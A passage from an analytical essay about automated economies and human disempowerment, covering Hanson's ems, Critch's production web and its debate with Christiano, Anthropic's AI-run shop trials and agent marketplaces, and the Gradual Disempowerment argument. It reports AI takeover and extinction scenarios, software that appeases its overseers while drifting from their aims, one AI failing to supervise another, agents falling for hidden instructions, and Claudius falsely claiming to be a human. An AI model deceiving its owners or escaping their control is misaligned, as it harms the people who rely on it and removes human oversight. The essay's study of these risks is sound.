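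Humans could not count on outvoting the ems either. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and suggests weighting votes by speed. If humans voted on the same terms, a trillion typical ems would have 125,000 votes for every human vote.

Hanson's account of the past is not very comforting either. Farmers and then industrial societies displaced almost all foragers, and when the first humans appeared, nearly all their close relatives died out. He notes that each new era has shared its gains more widely than the one before, but he expects the em era to break this pattern. Foragers owned no shares in the farms, and Hanson thinks that owning part of the em economy could save humans from the same fate.

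### Alexander's review and Hanson's reply

Alexander grants that ordinary humans could live off their investments "at least for a while". He is more worried about the ems, because he doubts that they would stay human for long. Employers could give them the effect of stimulants, without the side effects, to keep them focused on work. An em or its boss might also get direct control of the reward centre in the em's brain. Alexander expects that competition would turn ems into something "effectively inhuman", and that companies would eventually trade only with one another and serve nobody. He developed this idea further in a later essay.

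Caplan also thinks Hanson is too hopeful about how employers would treat ems. Hanson argued that threats of pain don't get good work out of creative people. Caplan answered that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked very well in fear of their lives, since they could not quit. If he is right, human shareholders would be living off terrorized ems, who would have little reason to respect their property.

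In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human traits are. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices problems a focused one would miss, and that love and friendship help people manage their relations with colleagues, so an employer who removed these traits would get a worse worker. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, was the sort of person employers in an em economy would want to copy, "pretty much just as he is".

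This is a good argument against drastic changes, especially early ones, but a weaker one against many small changes. A commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that an em who did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power could take over an industry, so whoever found such a change would make a fortune. An employer could try each change on one copy and delete the failures. Hanson replies in the book that brains are too complex for much redesign, but ems would have several thousand years of their own time to work on it. He told Alexander that he was not offering "any long term assurances".

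Hanson and Alexander also disagreed about whether ems would come before AI. AI researchers had told Hanson that in twenty years their specialities had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability. Even at 10 per cent every twenty years, getting there would take two centuries. Alexander replied that inventors usually build something new before they manage to copy biology, as the Wright brothers did with a plane that didn't flap its wings. He noted that researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm with a few hundred neurons. So far Alexander has been right, since AI already does a good deal of office work and nobody has uploaded a person.

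Hanson allowed for this possibility in footnotes to the 1994 article, where he wrote that people should prepare for AI in the same way, by diversifying, and that the argument against revolt also applies to AIs. Part of that argument does apply, since AIs that depend on human courts and banks would have a reason to keep those institutions working. But the part about social ties is much weaker, because an AI has no human relatives and no memories of a human childhood.

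### Ems and the Vile Offspring

Alexander's review compares the book with *Accelerando*. He says the economy of the Vile Offspring stayed with him as a mostly incomprehensible "black box", and that Hanson describes everything inside it. But Hanson's ems have much more in common with the novel's uploads than with the Vile Offspring. Hanson even noticed the weakness that ruins those uploads, writing in 1994 that copies of one person might do badly in trades that depend on creativity, because they think alike. In his scenario this is a minor handicap, because most of the work needs far less originality than Economics 2.0 does.

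Hanson and Stross also came up with some of the same devices. The rule that makes Amber liable for another copy's debts appears in a footnote to Hanson's article, where he suggests that families of copies could insure themselves against one another. The cat's sealed simulation of Manfred resembles Hanson's "safe", in which two ems who don't trust each other each put a copy. The copies discuss a secret, and a single bit of information comes out. Manfred objects to the deletion of his copy, but Hanson's ems would mostly see it as choosing not to remember an afternoon.

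Hanson's humans lose their wages but can keep their property, because the ems still earn wages, repay loans and pay rent. A human can hold shares in an em company without understanding what it does, just as most shareholders today couldn't design a car engine. The novel's humans lose their property as well, because ownership in Economics 2.0 rests on contracts that refer to what the traders know and want, which leaves humans nothing comparable to hold.

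Hanson describes ems as able to be happy, tired, proud or ashamed, but in the novel it is unclear whether the Vile Offspring feel anything. Hanson told Caplan that he was making no philosophical claim about whether ems are conscious, but Caplan suspects him of assuming they are. In another Econlib post, Caplan quotes Hanson's view that the few future humans who aren't robots may live well, while most of our descendants live near subsistence. Caplan translates this as humans being rich and machines being cheap to run. Anyone who doubts that ems are conscious will find Caplan's version more cheerful, and may wonder, as he does, why the book has so little about the people living off the ems.

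The biggest difference may be where each writer stops. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) calls *The Age of Em* too conservative to deal with later eras in which stranger minds might dominate. Stross spends half his novel on such an era. On Hanson's figures, it might begin quite soon. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Hanson expects the em economy to grow mainly by adding ems rather than by improving technology, so its energy use would probably grow nearly as fast as the economy. Thirteen doublings would raise energy use from today's level to almost all of that sunlight in little more than a year. Computers a thousand times as efficient would delay this by only ten months. Humans who owned farmland could then charge the ems a fortune for the sunlight that falls on it, but they would still need some of that light to grow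 food.

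## Companies that run without people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander considered what would happen if companies could do without even Hanson's ems, who remember having been human. He kept the fast growth of *The Age of Em* but gave the work to software that had never been a person. He called the outcome an ascended economy, which drifts out of human control until people have no part in it as workers, managers, owners or customers. The self-directed companies of *Accelerando* build a very similar economy around the sun.

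### Alexander's battery company

Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company pursues profit, but everyone involved wants the money or the battery for some other reason.

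The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software that makes better decisions. The shareholders could forbid any of this, but each change makes them richer. Later an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials. People with money in the fund could still withdraw it. Eventually software-run banks everywhere lend to software-run companies, which build mines, roads and factories for one another. By then, probably only a government could stop them.

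Two companies would be enough for an economy of this kind. In Alexander's example, one makes mining robots out of steel, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each pays the other in its own product. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore to make 30 tonnes of steel before it wears out. The number of robots can then triple each generation, so after twenty generations one robot has about 3.5 billion descendants, even if no one else wants steel.

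Alexander doubted that anyone would set up such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. He also expected that people would still ultimately own the stock, because even if one fund owns another, somebody must have put in the money at the start. A reader called Graeme commented on the essay that the first owners of AI companies would be extremely rich, and that automation could go no faster than people put AIs in charge.

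The remaining possibility is an accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that drove a book about fly genetics above $20 million on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other's program set its price 27 per cent above the first, so the price rose by about a quarter each round. Nobody bought the book at that price, and the loop did no harm. The steel loop is more dangerous because it can mine the materials it needs and keep running without a buyer.

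An economy might also drift away from what people want. If each company does 99 per cent of what its customer wants, a chain of a hundred companies does only about 37 per cent of what the person at the end wants. She can stop paying, though, and a company that depends on her money will have to respond. Drift becomes serious once the companies in the middle can survive without her money.

Alexander thought governments would struggle to regulate such companies. His example is a ride-hailing app that takes payment in bitcoin and pays a small bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. Police could arrest the programmer, but they would have to arrest every driver and passenger to destroy the company. This seems too pessimistic, because fines for a few hundred drivers would deter many of the others.

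He also mentions the DAO, an investment fund without managers that ran on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in its code and took about $50 million. A month later, most of the people running the network adopted new software that returned the money. They could overrule the fund's code because they controlled the computers it ran on.

Companies cleverer than their regulators would be harder to overrule. Alexander wrote that if Brazil banned paving over the Amazon, a superintelligent company that wanted to pave it would find a loophole. The only real protection would be to build companies that didn't want to do harm, and nobody knew how. Moravec met the same difficulty when he proposed writing the law into companies' software. Alexander didn't expect this future, though, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before anyone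 could build an economy around it.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told a more detailed version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, managers start using software to help them make decisions. They find that the software can direct their staff without them, and companies that use it outcompete those that don't. A board can overrule a manager who objects, but will lose business to rivals if it objects itself. Only an agreement or law binding the whole industry would stop this.

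Mostly automated companies then begin to prefer one another as partners because they close deals faster. Mining, construction, property and power companies join with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, and together they need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. Its workers leave with generous retirement packages and its products are very cheap, so few people want to stop it.

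Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to their own digital currencies, and regulators can no longer follow the money. In another version, regulators insist on detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose importance. Countries could prevent this by agreeing early on common rules.

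By now the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts are little help, because under American competition law they mainly consider whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting many cheap goods. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for food and power. A government that tried to stop the companies would also have to fight the people they feed. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

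Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA* as an example of harm that nobody in particular is responsible for. Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The two compare people who depend on the web to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. If people managed to shut the web down, they expect decades of hardship and possibly famine would follow. They would rather regulate beforehand, and point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which tests for dangers that a person eating dinner could never detect.

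Critch wrote several versions to show that the order of events hardly matters. Software might replace engineers before managers, or banks might automate instead of losing their customers. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its human managers would change very little.

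His fastest version takes less than two years. The companies are decentralized autonomous organizations, which run on shared software like the fund in Alexander's essay. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from objecting. Then they build factories that each produce five more factories a day. If each took up a hectare, the descendants of a single factory would cover all the land on Earth in about thirteen days.

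### Christiano's objection

Critch doesn't fully explain why the companies stop serving their owners. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, pressed him on this. Christiano agreed that competition would make companies automate, trade with one another and reinvest nearly all their profits. But he argued that software aligned with the shareholders, meaning software that tries to do what they want, would do the same and then pay out the proceeds when they asked. It would also warn the board if it saw a catastrophe coming, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

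Critch answered that the board might have told the software to stop consulting it. Suppose it takes a day to explain each large deal to the directors, while a rival's software closes the same deal in an hour. The directors tell the software to go ahead without them. It warns them that it will make more choices they would dislike, and they accept this because otherwise they would go out of business. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to agree, and competition law may forbid an agreement. The trader in Economics 2.0 who earns more by reading fewer of her programs' reports is in the same position.

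He also argued that small imperfections compound. A number just below 1, such as 0.9999, becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if nobody corrects the errors, and a shareholder whose dividends stop has a strong reason to investigate.

Christiano considers software misaligned if it keeps its directors satisfied from day to day while moving away from what they really want. If it takes their property and doesn't give it back when they ask, that is the kind of failure alignment researchers are trying to prevent. On this view, Critch's story is about alignment failing, rather than about companies competing even when alignment succeeds.

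Christiano also doubted that caring about people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 per cent of their income and one reinvests 95 per cent, spending the rest on people. He guessed that the generous company's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the company would be thousands of times richer than when it started. Critch agreed that the long-run disadvantage was tiny, but thought that companies with no purpose beyond growth could take over early on, while everyone else failed to agree on how to restrain them.

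Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. On his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output, and they had regulated companies and invaded countries over much smaller threats than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would know that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct this century through a race between two or more cultures to give up control of their technology. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3 per cent.

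Christiano's argument about shareholders is more convincing. It is hard to believe that directors would keep ordering their software to speed up while the oxygen ran out, or that the software would detect this and not report it. But the argument applies only to people who have an AI working for them. The gardener who rents her acre owns no shares, and a company perfectly aligned with its shareholders could still outbid her for the land. Christiano's objection also assumes that researchers will solve alignment before companies hand over control, but competition gives companies a reason not to wait.

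### Accelerando and the safety writers

Alexander first described the ascended economy in the review that compares *The Age of Em* with *Accelerando*, so he had the novel in mind. In the later essay, though, he credits the idea's inspiration to the philosopher Nick Land, who writes about capitalism as a process that humans don't control.

Critch cites Alexander's essay but doesn't mention Stross's novel. He likens his fastest version to "Autofac", a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick in which automated factories keep using up resources after a war and the survivors can't turn them off. Critch and Russell trace the idea of dangerous machines back to fiction, naming Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920). Alexander's review connects the novel with this line of thought, but it doesn't show that he or Critch got the idea from Stross.

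### Whether a company needs members

In both scenarios, companies can carry on without people in charge. A program can't legally own property, sign a contract or sue, but a company can. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already lets a program do these things through a company.

Bayern's method relies on the limited liability company, whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost however they like. Suppose a woman sets up a company with herself as the only member and puts $100,000 into it. She writes an operating agreement that commits the company to doing whatever a certain program decides, and then she resigns. Under a model law that many states have used, a company must close after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads the law as allowing the operating agreement to override this rule. The program would then control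 the company, which is a legal person, without being one itself.

He also suggested a way around the 90-day rule. The woman sets up two companies and makes each the sole member of the other before she leaves. Each company then still has a member, although no human is left in either.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued in 2019 that this stretches the statutes too far. Legislators wrote them assuming that companies have people behind them, and he didn't think judges would treat a rule about closing a company as permission to create one that belongs to nobody. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. He expected criminals to make the most use of such companies, because there would be nobody to send to prison. He also thought bans would do little good, since a company can move its registration to the most lenient state or country.

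Scherer is probably right about how a judge would treat a company with no members. Two companies that own each other are harder to object to, because each has a member on paper. Software hardly needs either arrangement, though, because a company whose owner never reads the accounts is legal and just as free of supervision. But the owner can still change her mind, sell the company or take the money out.

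Stross described the circular arrangement, in Manfred's web of companies, more than ten years before Bayern did. In the novel, companies also protect people. Amber gets away from her mother by becoming the slave of a company in Yemen, owned by a trust that she will control when she comes of age. This works because her mother has authority over her as a child but not as the company's property.

The bailiffs who chase Amber choose their legal system much as LoPucki feared. The refugees' ban on limited liability companies would make it harder for software to own things on Saturn.

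### AI-run shops

Real companies have begun to let AI run small businesses, with people on hand. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Under its instructions, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, restocked the shop and played the part of wholesaler.

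Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but it started again within days. Once, it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would make deliveries by hand.

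Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop did better with newer models and better tools. It expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. People still delivered the goods, approved purchases and stepped in when the business made mistakes. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids trading in onion futures.

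Anthropic had added the manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Sometimes the two programs spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash was a poor supervisor partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. The directors in Critch's story would face this problem if they asked one AI to monitor another.

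Andon Labs went further in 2026 by opening a shop in San Francisco. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the firm signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an AI agent named Luna, which advertised for human staff and interviewed them by phone. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. The shop's website calls it "AI-owned", but that is a marketing claim, since Andon Labs would still owe the rent if Luna overspent.

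The firm also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) highlights Mona's order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the staff explained that they would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

### Markets where software buys and sells

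Unlike a shop such as Claudius's, which still sells to people, the production web has software on both sides of the deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market of this kind, built mostly at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 AI agents ordered meals or building work for imaginary customers, and 300 others represented the businesses. The customers' agents searched a directory, asked questions, received offers and paid.

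Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as the order's value to the customer minus the price she paid. They valued an order with an average price of $20 at $40, so a customer who paid $18 gained $22. If the restaurant lacked something she had asked for, such as outdoor seating, they valued the order at zero and she lost $18.

When the simulation gave each agent the three best matches for its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. With a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

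The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, taking it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. They hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business an advantage of ten to thirty times, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving its food.

This resembles Critch's story, where fast companies choose other fast companies as partners. Those companies do it to save time, whereas these agents failed to wait and compare. A market with this flaw is far from the optimal trade of Economics 2.0, though better models may not have the flaw. Some models were already much harder to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, ignored nearly all the fake awards and hidden instructions that other models fell for.

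Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a similar market with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents haggled without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

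Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, though only one run counted. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

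The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated their deals 4.06 on average with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

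The people in the experiment were colleagues selling things they no longer wanted, and a business would probably notice sooner that its agent was getting poor prices. It can compare its profits with last year's, and if it keeps losing a tenth of the price to better-equipped rivals, it will have to get a better agent or close. Someone who sells a bicycle once in ten years has nothing to compare the price with. Her agent may be as faithful as Christiano hoped and still get her a bad deal. In the experiment, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same one to the same buyer for $65.

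## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence as well as income

People who have lost their wages and own no stock can still vote for a share of what machines produce. Moravec's pensions and most other plans for a world with little paid work depend on this. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that voting could also slowly lose its effect, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Jan Kulveit studies AI at Charles University in Prague, and his five co-authors include computer scientists David Duvenaud and David Krueger.

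Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions look after people. A city runs trains partly because commuters vote and partly because its offices need workers. The researchers call voting, strikes and boycotts explicit influence, and the city's need for workers implicit influence. They think implicit influence matters more, although people rarely notice it because no society has ever been without it. If software does the office work, commuters can still vote for trains, but the city no longer needs their work.

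*Gradual Disempowerment* uses "disempowered" to mean unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. People could become disempowered even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### An economy with fewer workers and customers

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of the country's output has gone to pay workers. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for one another. A coffee drinker can buy coffee because somebody needs her work and pays her for it.

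Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate, as in Critch's production web, and they describe two things that would speed this up. An employer pays payroll tax on a translator and has to follow rules about her hours and safety, but few such rules apply to software. Students who expect software to take over translation will train for something else, and the resulting shortage of translators will give companies another reason to buy the software.

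In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer while AI directs a growing share of the economy, much as Hanson's humans do. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen because land and energy become more expensive, as they did for the gardener, or because suppliers disappear. If only a few poor customers still want water pumps for houses, a factory may switch to making cooling pumps for data centres. Some things could stay very cheap, so a person might have endless virtual worlds to explore but no affordable home. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm.

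### Culture that no longer needs people

"Gradual Disempowerment", in its section on culture, treats ideas, habits and stories as things that compete to spread. A bread recipe spreads because it feeds people. Harmful ideas spread too, but the damage they do is limited, because a sect that tells its members to stop eating soon dies out.

The limit disappears if software can write, recommend and read. Such software could keep promoting the sect's beliefs after the last member had starved. It could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most persuasive one before people had learned to be wary of it.

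Kulveit and colleagues' early example of culture spreading without people is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality even in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that Sydney spread because models could easily reproduce it. But it also spread because people found it entertaining, so it isn't a very good example.

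Human culture could also flourish and still matter less. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than earlier generations did, but their communities have little influence over the countries they live in.

### Governments that no longer need citizens

Governments depend on citizens for money, soldiers and obedience. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed willing soldiers. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

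If AI companies pay most of the taxes, a government gains less from having healthy, educated citizens. If drones and surveillance software replace police and soldiers, the government no longer needs thousands of people to follow its orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, especially one that might include their neighbours. Surveillance software could also help stop a protest before a crowd formed. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to challenge without an AI's help.

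Elections could continue throughout. Ministers would still sign the laws, but software would have proposed and written them and told the ministers what they were allowed to do.

### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) develops the point about taxes. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need prosperous taxpayers, so he has little to gain from building schools. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect on governments. They expect it to affect companies too, since technology firms offer high pay and free meals only because they need staff.

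Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment, cites evidence that for each 1 per cent of GDP a country earns from resources, it tends to collect 0.2 percentage points less of its GDP in tax. At that rate, a country that earned 30 per cent of its GDP from oil would collect about 6 points less. Molla adds that people who pay less tax have less reason to demand accountability.

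Oil states differ a great deal, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they have reason to fear a revolt. If so, Omanis have their hospitals partly because they are able to rebel, and a government with automated police would have much less reason to fear a revolt.

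Norway is a more encouraging case. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Another study (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Rich democracies might therefore cope well with AI revenue. But the Norwegian government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil. Norwegians still do most of the country's work, so their government has never had to decide how to treat citizens it didn't need.

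### How one loss leads to another

If companies stop paying people, the state can act as a check by taxing the companies and handing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes people depend even more on the state. Suppose a government gets $90 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, so that a general strike would ruin it. If it later collects that $90 from AI companies and pays everyone an allowance, stopping the allowance would ruin the people and save the government money.

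Companies can also use their wealth to change laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If voters ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more control over what they read, which is risky if the state also needs them less and less.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post from February 2025, Kulveit complains that people answer a worry about one part of society by relying on another. If they are told that AI will take away people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. If they are told that the state may stop serving people, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but objects that the economy, the state and culture would all be losing their need for people at the same time.

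Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, wrote the most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He asks why institutions that reinforce one another and start out in fairly good shape wouldn't keep one another that way. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the reinforcement could easily go in the other direction, which is true but barely answers the question. Lost wages might be a large enough shock to weaken the state and culture, or a working democracy might absorb it, but neither side offers an estimate.

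### Proposed measures and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure the process before trying to stop it. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how much popular content people still create, and how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

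To limit AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise human participation. They also suggest ways to strengthen people's influence, such as faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent each person's interests and can keep up with other software. They expect the limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them, and countries that obey it may fall behind countries that don't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

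Taxes illustrate the problems. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that governments already have the staff and audits to collect a tax on AI, but that companies could lobby over its design, move abroad or restructure to avoid it, as they do in "Lobsters". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing tokens, the small units of text used to meter AI use, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. In support, it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. A token tax would also make the government more dependent on AI for revenue, and that dependence is what causes the problem.

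To reduce this risk, Davidson suggests that the state could use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would have an income that didn't depend on a new vote every year. They would still depend on the state to protect their accounts, but taking away money that people already own is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

### Owners with honest AI advisers

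Davidson doubts that all humans would lose power. If human wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the AI systems. If AI systems earned wages, competition would push those wages down towards running costs, as it does for Hanson's ems, and the systems would have almost nothing to save. People could also tax whatever was left. He expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to end up with most of the power, and he considers that a serious risk in itself.

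A commenter objected that by this reasoning no company could ever grow, because competition would push its revenue down to its costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend and use the surplus to get further ahead. Davidson conceded that AI wages wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close.

Someone replying for Kulveit pointed out that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good their advisers were. They added that a worker can keep working if she loses her savings, but a pensioner may starve without her pension. So even if capital income fully replaced wages, people would be more vulnerable to a single theft or change in the law.

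Davidson's argument about the people at the top is harder to answer. He thinks dozens of people control the few countries and companies that lead in AI. If those people have truthful AI advisers smarter than any human, the advisers will warn them that they are about to lose control, and they will try to prevent it. He can't see why so few people would fail to reach an agreement. He guesses that even these people losing power, despite AI that does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

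Kulveit replied by asking whose AI it would be. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials would gradually be reduced to approving its decisions. Or it might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. He compared the officials to the British king. Medieval kings could spend the customs revenue collected for them, but His Majesty's Revenue and Customs now collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them.

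The example is weaker than it looks, because kings didn't lose their power without noticing. As a commenter pointed out, Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to Louis XVI. The history shows that someone can keep a title after losing control, but it also suggests that powerful people fight to keep control, as Davidson expects.

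Another co-author answered that leaders might see the danger and accept it. A leader could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others, because a leader who refused might not stay powerful long enough to benefit. The co-author also expected safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would keep people from using it even after researchers learned how to build it.

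In his critique, Davidson also tries to make the best case for the thesis. In his version, companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers, because customers like it. People who still want honest AI become a minority, and others take their warnings as insults. Many people decide that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought such a large change was unlikely. He noted that culture often changes because an older generation dies off, and he didn't expect that to happen here.

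The two sides also disagree about whether money protects people from bad ideas. Davidson thinks rich consumers will demand culture that is good for them. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what consumers want. He thinks, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money have influenced Elon Musk's views. A more hopeful commenter cited Voltaire, whom the French court read even though he mocked it, because few writers on its own side were as witty. Cheap AI would give every side witty writers. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1 per cent of AI content, their content might be just as entertaining as the rest, and people might prefer its message.

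It makes little difference to a retired accountant who owns no shares whether her influence passes to software or to forty executives, but it matters more for what governments should do. Breaking up concentrated power would deal with most of the danger if Davidson is right, but if Kulveit is right, a thousand smaller companies would replace people just as quickly.

### Whether voters would act in time

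Davidson also argues that a slow danger leaves people time to respond, and that once it has begun they will understand it better and have better AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by then the same process will have weakened the voters, officials and journalists who would have to respond.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the gradual disempowerment argument for leaving out resistance almost entirely. He points out that it includes only feedback loops that make the danger worse. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence to it. He also expects countries to respond differently, with the European Union, for instance, protecting workers better than the United States. He thinks fear of advanced AI might disrupt society before the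 AI itself does.

His historical examples only partly support his argument. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The government could also use human soldiers against the rioters. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI are a stronger example. They had bargaining power because studios needed them, the sort of power that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

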